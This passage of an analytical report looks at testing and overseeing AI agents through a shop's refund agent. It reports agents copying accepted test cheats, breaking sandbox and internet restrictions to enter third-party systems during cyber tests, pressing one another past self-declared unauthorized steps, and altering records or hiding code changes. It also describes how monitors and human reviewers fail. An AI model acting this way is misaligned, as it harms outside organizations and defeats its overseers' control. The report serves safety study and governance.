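The profile also depends on self-assessment. The shop chooses its own risk tier, writes its own tests and decides whether the agent has passed. The Forum separates the deployment owner from the person accountable for risk, which gives the second person a chance to object, but in a small company one manager might hold both roles. None of the three gates requires an outside reviewer, though an auditor or regulator could later use the record to see who approved what, if the shop kept it honestly.

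The shop also has less reason to look for valid claims that its agent refused than for mistaken payments, which cost it money. The Forum asks companies to consider fairness and effects on people outside the organization, and its definition of consequential events is broad enough to include a refusal. But the playbook gives customers no right to see the profile, learn why the agent refused a claim or appeal to a person.

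Loosemore's advice to organizations that deal with customers' agents would fill part of this gap. It is to give people a receipt for what an agent did in their name and a way to challenge or undo it. The shop could do the same for its own agent's decisions by sending each customer it refuses the reason and the name of an employee who can reverse the decision. It could then record successful appeals in section F and raise the agent's payment limit only if the rate of wrongful refusals is low.

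## Whether agents fail in ways that chatbot tests miss

The authorization profile calls for test results before a company gives an agent authority, so it is only as reliable as those tests. A typical chatbot test scores the reply to a question. Testing the refund agent means judging a whole sequence of tool calls and messages, and the resulting changes to the shop's database and bank account.

### How errors compound

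If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, it completes an *n*-step task without error with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% reliability per step, it completes a 100-step task without error about 37% of the time.

| Reliability per step | 3 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 97% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 98% | 90% |

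The agent in the middle row would score 99% on a test of single replies, whether its job was to settle a refund in three steps or manage the shop's suppliers in a hundred. To finish 90% of the 100-step tasks, it would have to make about a tenth as many errors per step.

The formula treats every error as final, which is often too pessimistic. A coding agent that writes a faulty line may see a test fail and fix it. A refund agent that gets an order number wrong may receive an error message and try again. If an agent made errors on 1% of its steps but repaired 80% of them, only 0.2% of its steps would leave a lasting error, and its success rate on 100-step tasks would rise from 37% to 82%. The formula is also too pessimistic if errors cluster. An agent that misread its instructions in one task out of a hundred, and then got every step of that task wrong, would be 99% reliable per step and would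 complete 99% of its 100-step tasks, not the 37% that the formula predicts.

Recovery depends on some sign that a step went wrong. A mistaken refund gives none, because the payment system still returns an ordinary confirmation.

A long record of earlier steps can also make an agent's later steps less reliable. In September 2026, Anthropic examined a run in which one of its models, Claude Mythos 5, attacked real computer systems while its written reasoning described them as simulated. The investigators showed tool results from the run, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model, which were much more likely to read them as evidence of a real system. A test made of separate questions would therefore have suggested that the model could tell real systems from simulated ones. This is only one run, but it is direct evidence that a failure can occur in a long sequence of steps and largely disappear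 when the steps are tested separately.

### One success and success every time

An agent that succeeds in 90% of attempts is almost certain to succeed at least once in ten tries, but it has a 35% chance of succeeding in all ten. The first figure is useful when a programmer can have an agent write ten versions of a function, run tests on them and keep one that works. The second is more useful to a shop whose agent issues refunds, because the first attempt already pays out money and the shop can't choose the best of ten.

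An average of 90% can also describe two different agents. One might have a 10% chance of error on every claim, while the other always gets the same 90% of claims right and the rest wrong. Testers can distinguish them by running each claim several times. The second agent is easier to manage if the claims it gets wrong have something in common, such as involving two orders, because the shop can then send those claims to an employee.

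### What agent tests measure

Many agent tests now examine how an agent reached its result as well as the result. Lassiter and Bent describe the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which uses common software to run nine benchmarks in areas such as web navigation, scientific research, software engineering and customer service. Its designers wanted results to be easier to compare, since the cost of running an agent varies with its scaffold. They also included automated analysis of agents' logs, because agents often find shortcuts that raise their scores without doing the intended work.

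Other measures focus on tool calls. One benchmark in the survey counts a response as correct only if the agent chooses all the right tools and inputs, or makes no call when none is needed. The Tool Dexterity Index gives one point for the best use of a tool and deducts one for misuse and half a point for ignoring a better tool. Suppose the refund agent had ten opportunities to use tools. If it made the best use of a tool eight times, misused one once and ignored a better one once, it would score (8 − 1 − 0.5) / 10 = 0.65. The score would be the same whether the misused tool looked up the wrong order or paid the wrong customer, so the shop would need a separate count of mistaken payments.

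Evaluators also measure the length of task an agent can complete, usually in the time a skilled person would need for it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports the length at which an agent succeeds half the time. If an agent completed half of all eight-hour tasks and was equally likely to fail in each hour of work, it would reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about two and a half hours, and 99% only on tasks of about seven minutes. Real agents don't fail at a constant rate, but a company that needs near-certainty should expect to assign tasks much shorter than the reported length.

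Agents now work for longer than the usual chatbot test lasts. The runs that Anthropic investigated involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, although an hour of a model's work isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's. Difficult benchmarks still have unsolved tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, before July 2026, the company's models had never produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. They had solved the other 700 at least once, but this is a generous count because it gives full credit for one success in any number of attempts.

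In 2025, an international network of national AI safety institutes, including those of Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom, jointly tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks. The participants were mainly trying to work out how to run such tests, so the exercise is better evidence about methods than about which agents are safe.

Some failures are easy to miss even with good benchmarks. In case studies on its alignment blog, Anthropic describes agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabeling a transcript.

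### Testing the model with everything around it

A model's behavior can depend heavily on the software and instructions around it. After its July incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise computer infrastructure while working on ExploitGym tasks. The company found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production scaffold and system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model.

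Testing the model without those protections might greatly overestimate the danger of the product, but testing only the product could miss what the same model might do in the company's own laboratory, where the incident happened. Neither test can replace the other, and even a small change to the model's surroundings may make an old result misleading.

The AI Agent Index suggests that few developers publish tests of whole agents. Its latest edition, from February 2026, covers 30 products as they stood at the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific system cards for only four: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The developers of 25 products disclosed no internal safety results, and the researchers found no information about outside testing for 23. Developers were more willing to publish scores for their agents' capabilities, and did so for nine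 products.

Companies that publish no results may still have run the tests, and they may share the results privately with large customers. But the shop would find it hard to compare products. Business platforms, which the shop would be most likely to buy, lacked public information in 66% of the safety fields that the index checked, compared with 44% for chat products.

The division of work among companies makes this worse. Staufer and colleagues give the example of HubSpot's Breeze, a platform on which businesses set up their own agents. HubSpot can't foresee every use, and its customers can't inspect the model. The refund agent has the same problem. The Forum's proposal that providers and adopters develop tests together would help if providers were willing to share their failures.

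### Cheating that spreads between agents

Even a thorough test of one agent may not show how it behaves among others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments; Vaid recorded the design and main predictions before running each one. The experiments used six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each working session of a model as one agent.

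The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions prohibited writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Agents that followed these rules either handed in a correct solution despite the failed test or pointed out that the test was wrong. An agent cheated if it made its code return the wrong answer that the test expected.

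Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The shares below come from several experiments with different conditions, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the task | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labeled accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all such cheats | 34% |
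| At least one cheating neighbor in a network of 256 agents, with no labels | 44% |

The label made a large difference. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. After identical warnings from an honest agent, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the software had already accepted it. In one comparison, agents worked alone and saw no teammate's cheat. Even so, 30 of 68 cheated when told that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 when they were not told.

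Something similar could happen at the shop if several refund agents shared a case history. Suppose one agent marked a missing photograph as "received" to get past a check, and the software accepted the claim. The next agent would see in the history that the method had worked and that the shop had apparently approved it. Tests that started each agent with an empty history would miss this.

Vaid concludes that testing agents in isolation misses a form of misalignment that arises between them. The experiments support this, but they also suggest that seeing a record of an earlier cheat matters more than who wrote it. When the cheat appeared as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with 84 of 84 when it appeared as a teammate's. Two small open models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, although they had no tools and gave only a single reply. A chatbot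 tester could therefore reproduce part of the effect by pasting the record into a prompt. But it is hard to know which record to paste, because agents write it as they work.

The habit of cheating didn't always last. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. Clearing the record between tasks may therefore be an easy precaution.

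The models also behaved differently from one another. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Hu and colleagues, whom Vaid cites, found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so one experiment is a poor basis for ranking companies. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. It is unknown how often agents would start cheating in ordinary office work, or whether cheating would spread as readily there.

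### Agents that reached real systems during tests

Some of the clearest evidence comes from cybersecurity tests. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reported that their agents had entered outside organizations' computer systems during such tests while looking for a hidden piece of data or the solution to an exercise. The testers had not meant the tests to include those systems.

OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They got around both restrictions, shared what they found, and in July entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI says they obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and login credentials for some of its systems. They also gained control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also reached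 other third parties, including a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs. A monitoring tool had raised an alert on June 27, but staff decided the test could continue.

Much of this activity didn't even help the agents cheat. The agents overwhelmingly discussed tasks that no OpenAI model had solved. Most of them already had the correct answer, but they had read about the benchmark online and inferred that the answer alone wouldn't earn a pass. They kept trying for days to satisfy a check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't contain.

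The agents also influenced one another. One agent described its next action as unauthorized in its written reasoning and paused. Another then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent carried on. Some agents declined to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. This influence resembles the copying in Vaid's experiments, but nobody controlled the conditions here, so it's hard to say how much each message contributed.

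Anthropic's incidents began with a configuration mistake that left Claude connected to the internet, although testers had told it that it had no access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed had led to unauthorized access at three organizations. In the most serious case, the agents reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, harmful code that Claude Mythos 5 had put online ran on 15 outside systems. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in test runs that its first review had missed.

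Google's case came to light in September. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that, according to Google, a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies, which the model had treated as part of the exercise.

The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar experience when it tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. That rate is 21%, compared with about one in 23,500 in Anthropic's first review. The two groups of runs were very different, so the gap doesn't measure a change in the model, and a failure rate means little without a description of the test. At the lower rate, an evaluator who ran 100 tests would have less than a 0.5% chance of seeing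 the problem.

None of these models had all the safeguards of a public product, and testers had told them to attack something. The refund agent has no such instruction, but milder cases have occurred outside tests of this kind. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude working around access restrictions and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less serious and says they had minimal impact. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that one of them was an invented tip to the police.

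The companies have given little information about the financial cost. OpenAI refers to "significant cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no sum. It paused some training, moved staff to security and safety work, and in late August was still holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behavior. Anthropic also paused some training and reassigned teams, which had to meet security criteria before returning to their usual work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The organizations whose systems the agents entered also had to investigate and repair those systems. Two of the three organizations in Anthropic's first review hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them.

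### Ordinary safety engineering

A skeptic could say that all this calls for better engineering, not a new theory of agents. Carmakers test brakes in a moving car as well as on a bench, and banks rehearse whole payment systems before they switch them on. Anthropic believes that its four incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended, and checking that kind of isolation is an old security practice.

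Some chatbots can now act as well as answer. Of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index, 12 are chat applications with tools. Staufer and colleagues note that people can use the same chat window to ask a simple question or to start a series of actions on websites, and that they may not anticipate which requests will lead to action. Testing only the answers of such a product would be inadequate even by the standards of chatbot testing.

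Several of these failures also occur in systems that are not agents. Errors compound in any long process, including a long conversation with a chatbot that has no tools. Double payments, excessive permissions and faulty connections between components were problems in software long before language models. Agents make these problems larger because they take more steps and have more access, but the remedies are familiar.

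Persistence after failure is harder to fit into this account. A chatbot without tools can respond to an impossible question with a wrong answer or a refusal, and then it stops. An agent can keep looking for another route, which may involve somebody else's property. The ability to try again makes the 37% figure too pessimistic, but it also kept OpenAI's agents working on tasks they had no legitimate way to finish. Ordinary software can also retry a failed operation thousands of times, but it repeats a step that a programmer chose.

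Anthropic's second review of its incidents also weakens the purely technical explanation. In July the company had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure, because the models had been told that everything was simulated. In September it withdrew much of that defense. Investigators restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of its run and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 responded better in a similar experiment, attacking much less often after investigators added clues that it had no authorization.

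Anthropic also acknowledges that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. When it later built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. The exercise was a simulation, and the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that it was, so they could behave better in a real system. More generally, tests can't cover every situation, and an agent can search for situations that the testers left out.

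Two other failures seem special to agents, at least in their present form. One is the spread of bad methods through a record that agents both read and write. Vaid's agents read about a trick and then wrote their own versions, whereas computer viruses spread by copying code. The other is that a test can cause the harm it was designed to detect. An agent that breaks into a company during a test harms a real company, while a chatbot that gives a dangerous answer in a laboratory has not yet hurt anyone, so evaluators of agents need to secure the test as carefully as the product.

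The refund agent is much less exposed to these failures than a research agent that can write and run code. It has only a few tools, and permission checks block most of the ways it could work around an obstacle. Given the incidents, the shop could still test the agent on claims it can't properly settle, such as one with a missing order record or two contradictory policies. The agent would pass if it stopped and handed the claim to an employee. A test set in which every claim has a correct answer wouldn't measure whether it does this.

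## Whether human oversight keeps up with agents

Tests miss some failures, so companies count on people to catch the rest. Singapore's framework, the joint cyber guidance and the World Economic Forum's authorization profile all call for a person to approve certain actions or watch the agent work. At the online shop, this helps only if an employee spots a bad refund in time to stop it.

### How people supervise agents at work

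Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise agents in real use. The company analyzed millions of interactions from Claude Code, its coding agent, and its public API, which other companies' software uses to call its models. It could follow whole sessions in Claude Code. It could see only single tool calls on the API, but from thousands of customers.

Half of unattended runs in Claude Code ended within about 45 seconds, because the agent finished or asked a question, or because the user interrupted it. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one run in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the agent more or given it harder tasks.

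As users gained experience, they moved from approving the agent's actions (being in the loop) to monitoring it and stepping in when needed (being on the loop). People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of runs compared with 5% for new users.

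Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring. That is plausible, but the study doesn't measure how much harm the interruptions prevented. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). The next most common reason was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Nobody knows how many harmful actions users failed to interrupt. Programmers can also test code and restore an earlier version, so watching and stepping in works better for them than it would for a shop that has already sent a payment.

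On the API, people were involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes detected a person who wasn't there. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, but the share may be higher for the refund agent. Nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, whereas the refund agent emails a customer on every claim, and Anthropic gives an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action.

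Anthropic concludes that governments shouldn't require people to approve every action an agent takes, since this would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company sells the agent it studied, so it benefits from fewer approvals. Its data, which end in early 2026, show how people supervise agents but not how well they do it. Experiments are better evidence of how well people supervise.

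### What people approve

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the user's request, such as reading bank transactions or publicly announcing the user's trip. Participants who had to approve every action still let through 40% of these. The share falls to 32% without one arguably helpful action, a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of them approved.

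Another group first set a rule of "always allow", "ask me" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. This group did worse, letting 60% of the excessive actions through. Participants chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of what the agent asked for. They had fewer requests to judge than the first group, about 11 instead of 18, so reducing the number of prompts doesn't by itself make people more careful. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because participants who chose "never" for a kind of action didn't see those requests.

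What the prompt shows makes a difference. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, but the agent has built the file from raw invoices, and an ordinary prompt doesn't reveal this. The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, with one of four kinds of prompt:

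| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Each group had only 20 people, and the difference between the last two rows could be chance. The volunteers were also unpaid, and real agents make far fewer unsafe requests. Still, the shop could easily apply the general lesson by adding the note about a replacement to a prompt that reads "Pay 240 euros, damaged kettle", which would give the employee a reason to refuse.

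These sessions were too short for anyone to get very tired, so fatigue can't fully explain bad approvals. People also trust plausible work too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of "automation bias" in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. This is the tendency to rely on automated output and discount signs that it is wrong. Its strength seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for the result.

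Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed this with a coding agent in *Looks Fine to Me*. Each of their 36 participants completed six programming tasks, and in two of the tasks the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks didn't catch. The researchers had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants failed to fix the hidden error in 43 of 71 cases, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence in the result 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the error, compared with 5.8 minutes where they didn't.

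A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors right after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task without errors came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks differed in difficulty. If the pattern holds, the shop's employees would check most carefully just after a bad refund and relax after a good run, and with a 1% error rate they would mostly see good runs.

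### Approval fatigue and the supervision paradox

Approval fatigue sets in when people have approved so many harmless requests that they stop reading new ones. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of the coding agent's permission requests. This is consistent with fatigue but doesn't prove it, because a careful reviewer would also accept nearly all requests if nearly all were harmless.

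Accident reports are more informative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the action had gone through under automatic approval, which some users switch on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt contained too little information for the user to judge the action. Some reports involved both problems. These reports can't show how often automatic approval works well, but they show that excessive prompts can lead people to stop reviewing actions altogether.

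Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. Software that learned from past clicks could therefore treat approvals an employee gave when tired as standing permission.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable as requests pile up. Sending every action to this reviewer was less safe than sending only some of them. This result follows from the assumption that the reviewer tires, and nobody has yet measured how quickly real reviewers of agents tire over a working day. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that researchers have rarely tested whether findings about reviewing an AI's suggestions also apply to reviewing its autonomous actions.

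The World Economic Forum acknowledges these problems in its 2026 playbook, even though its authorization profile relies on human checkpoints. It describes a "supervision paradox", in which people must supervise agents whose actions are too complex for them to evaluate. People's attention also fades, agents may act faster than anyone can review, and supervisors may lack the expertise to judge a model's reasoning. The playbook warns that review may then be done only for show.

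The agent's speed is already a problem for the supervisor who watches the small refunds. If the agent pays 900 of them in an eight-hour day, it pays one every 32 seconds. A supervisor who needs two minutes to examine a refund could check about a quarter of them, and the agent would probably pay each one before the supervisor finished examining it.

The playbook's remedies are to rotate approvers, manage their attention, set escalation time limits that match the agent's speed, and test reviewers on cases with known answers. Rotation may help with tiredness, but it won't help if no reviewer understands the case. Testing is the most useful remedy because it would show whether the others work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly suggests planting known errors among real requests and capping each reviewer's workload.

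The shop could plant 20 bad refunds over a month and secretly block the payments. If the employee caught 16, the best estimate of the catch rate would be 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. The shop would need to plant a few hundred errors to get a precise figure, but that many might make the employee unusually suspicious.

### What review costs and what it saves

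Even a reliable reviewer may cost more than the errors they prevent. Suppose, with illustrative figures, that the shop's agent decides all 1,000 daily refund requests, 900 small and 100 large, and an employee can review its decisions before payment. The agent wrongly pays 1% of requests, losing 30 euros on a small one and 330 on a large one. Each review takes two minutes of the employee's time, at 30 euros an hour, and reviewing catches 80% of errors.

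1. Without review, the agent makes 9 small errors and 1 large one. The shop loses 9 × 30 = 270 euros on the small ones and 330 on the large one, or 600 euros in total.
2. With full review, employees spend 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours, which costs 1,000 euros. They miss a fifth of the errors, so the shop still loses 120 euros. The total is 1,120 euros.
3. If employees review only the large refunds, they spend 200 minutes, which costs 100 euros. The shop loses 66 euros on large errors and the full 270 on small ones. The total is 436 euros.

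| Policy | Cost of review | Loss on small refunds | Loss on large refunds | Daily total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 270 | 330 | 600 euros |
| Review everything | 1,000 | 54 | 66 | 1,120 euros |
| Review large refunds only | 100 | 270 | 66 | 436 euros |

Each review costs 1 euro. It prevents an average loss of 24 cents on a small refund (80% of 1% of 30 euros) and 2.64 euros on a large one. The cost of a review equals the loss it prevents when a mistaken payment would lose the shop 125 euros, so a threshold of 100 euros is about right for these figures.

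*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a book released as a preprint in October 2026, expresses the same trade-off as a formula. If *a* is the share of actions that nobody reviews, *c* the cost of one review and *h* the expected harm from one unreviewed action, the expected cost per action is:

*T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)*

The first term is the cost of review and the second is the harm from unreviewed actions. *β* measures how far errors spread when other unreviewed actions build on them. If errors don't spread, *β* is zero, and a company should review everything when *h* is greater than *c* and nothing when *h* is smaller. For the shop, *c* is 1 euro and *h* is 0.30 euros for a small refund and 3.30 euros for a large one, so the formula also implies reviewing only the large ones.

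If errors do spread, reviewing some small refunds becomes worthwhile. With the book's example value of *β* = 1.5, the best policy is to check 200 small refunds a day and leave the other 78% unreviewed. But this would save the shop only about 20 euros a day compared with checking none, and a real saving would be smaller, because the formula assumes that reviewers catch every error. The book presents the formula as a conceptual model and says that nobody has estimated its parameters from real deployments.

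The shop's calculation also assumes the same catch rate at any workload. If the rate fell to 40% when employees had to review all 1,000 claims, full review would cost 1,360 euros a day. The loss on large refunds would rise from 66 to 198 euros because employees had used up their attention on small ones. Reviewing only the large refunds is less sensitive to a drop in the catch rate, and it remains cheaper than no review as long as employees catch more than about 30% of the errors.

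Harm to other people, such as customers whose valid claims the shop refuses, is missing. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the ordinary prompt rejected 8% of harmless requests. At that rate, the shop's employees would stop about eight valid large refunds a day.

The calculation is least useful for rare and irreversible harm. Suppose one request in a million led the agent to publish the shop's customer records, at a cost of 500,000 euros. This would add an average of 500 euros a day, nearly as much as all the wrong refunds together, but it might not happen for years. Paying the 500,000 euros would not undo the disclosure either. For a job such as rejecting applicants or treating patients, the calculation would also have to put a price on harm that many people would refuse to trade off against an employee's time.

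### Alternatives to approving every action

Hard limits on an agent's permissions work even when the human reviewer is tired. If the refund agent has no tool for publishing or exporting customer records, nobody has to notice and reject a request to do so. Limits can also reduce the number of permission prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure of an 84% drop in prompts when Claude Code runs in a sandbox, where it can act freely within fixed boundaries. These boundaries protect users only if someone sets them correctly, and Anthropic failed to do so when it accidentally left the cybersecurity tests connected to the internet.

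Limits don't work for actions that are sometimes right and sometimes wrong. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement where software blocks the most dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. The shop's authorization profile already sorts actions in much the same way. If employees check only the large refunds, they review 100 payments a day instead of 1,000.

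Making actions reversible gives people more time. The shop could hold small refunds until the evening and send them together. If the supervisor noticed at four o'clock that the agent had approved 60 claims for the same undamaged kettle, the shop could cancel them before any money was sent. Customers would wait a few hours longer, which seems worthwhile if it lets the supervisor prevent a loss rather than only watch it happen. This wouldn't work for messages to customers, since a promise sent in the morning may already have consequences by the evening.

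Automated monitors can check every action without getting tired. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model decides whether to block each potentially harmful action. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't persuade it to allow a harmful action. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the software stops and prompts a person. Anthropic found that the monitor blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real actions that exceeded the agent's instructions. The company says auto mode is much safer than having no approvals but doesn't replace careful human review when the stakes are high.

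If a monitor did equally well on refunds and sent whatever it flagged to an employee, it would flag about 12 claims a day, including 8 of the 10 errors. At the same 80% catch rate, the shop's daily total would fall to about 214 euros, plus the cost of running the monitor. But the refund monitor would probably do worse, because a false claim about a cracked kettle can look exactly like a true one, while many coding mistakes are visible in the command itself.

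The employee could also approve an action despite the monitor's warning. In a third group in Yan's experiment, a model allowed some actions and referred the others to the participant. It referred all seven excessive actions every time, but participants still approved 46% of them. A monitor that blocks actions outright avoids this problem, but customers whose valid claims it blocks by mistake lose out unless they can appeal.

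The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier AI systems are becoming harder to monitor. A company that replaces its reviewers with a monitor therefore needs to keep testing the monitor, for example with the same planted errors it would use to test employees.

Human oversight also needs people who can still do the work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends reserving a share of decisions for humans, which keeps up their skills and produces examples for training AI systems. If the shop's employees decided 20 claims a day without seeing the agent's answers, it would take them an hour in total, at three minutes per claim. The shop could then compare their decisions with the agent's and look into every disagreement, including cases where the agent would have refused a valid claim.

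## Whether existing law reached the agent incidents of 2026

Testing and supervision did not stop OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents from entering other organizations' computer systems, so regulators had to work out how the law allowed them to respond. They relied on general laws about AI models, personal data and consumer protection. Their progress therefore tests the claim that agents don't need their own legal category.

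### What the EU's AI Office could demand

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, when the unit using them had 36 staff. As Stan (2026) explains in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, it can demand documents, run evaluations and request access to a model. A company that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover, or 1.2 billion euros for a developer with a turnover of 40 billion. According to Soares, the AI Office can also ask a developer to restrict a model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.

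Developers' duties under the AI Act had applied since August 2025, but the AI Office couldn't enforce them until August 2026, after the first incidents. OpenAI's agents got into RubyGems, a site that distributes software for the Ruby programming language, in May 2026 and into Hugging Face in July. Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that senior Commission officials responded to the news on July 31 by saying that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks.

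By September 21, the Commission had sent its first formal requests for information. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen described them on October 9 to the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise on the Act. She said they went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered external evaluation, the monitoring of how people use models, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

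OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both had already volunteered documents about their incidents, but the AI Office considered these insufficient, and in November the Commission asked for more. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

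On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January. But a Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months after its powers began, the AI Office has therefore used only the mildest of them in these cases.

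### Whether the Act covers a company's own tests

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development, and the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during tests. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent's escape during development meant the company had put it into service.

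A Commission official took a different view in the same report, which Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarizes. The official said the Commission wouldn't enforce the Act during testing but could once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the OpenAI incident affected customers in the EU.

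The comparison makes sense for the victim, because a company whose database an agent enters suffers the same harm whether the agent was a product or an experiment. But it is an odd basis for a law meant to prevent harm. Under the official's reading, a developer could run a dangerous test behind a badly configured firewall, and the AI Office would have no case unless the agent got out.

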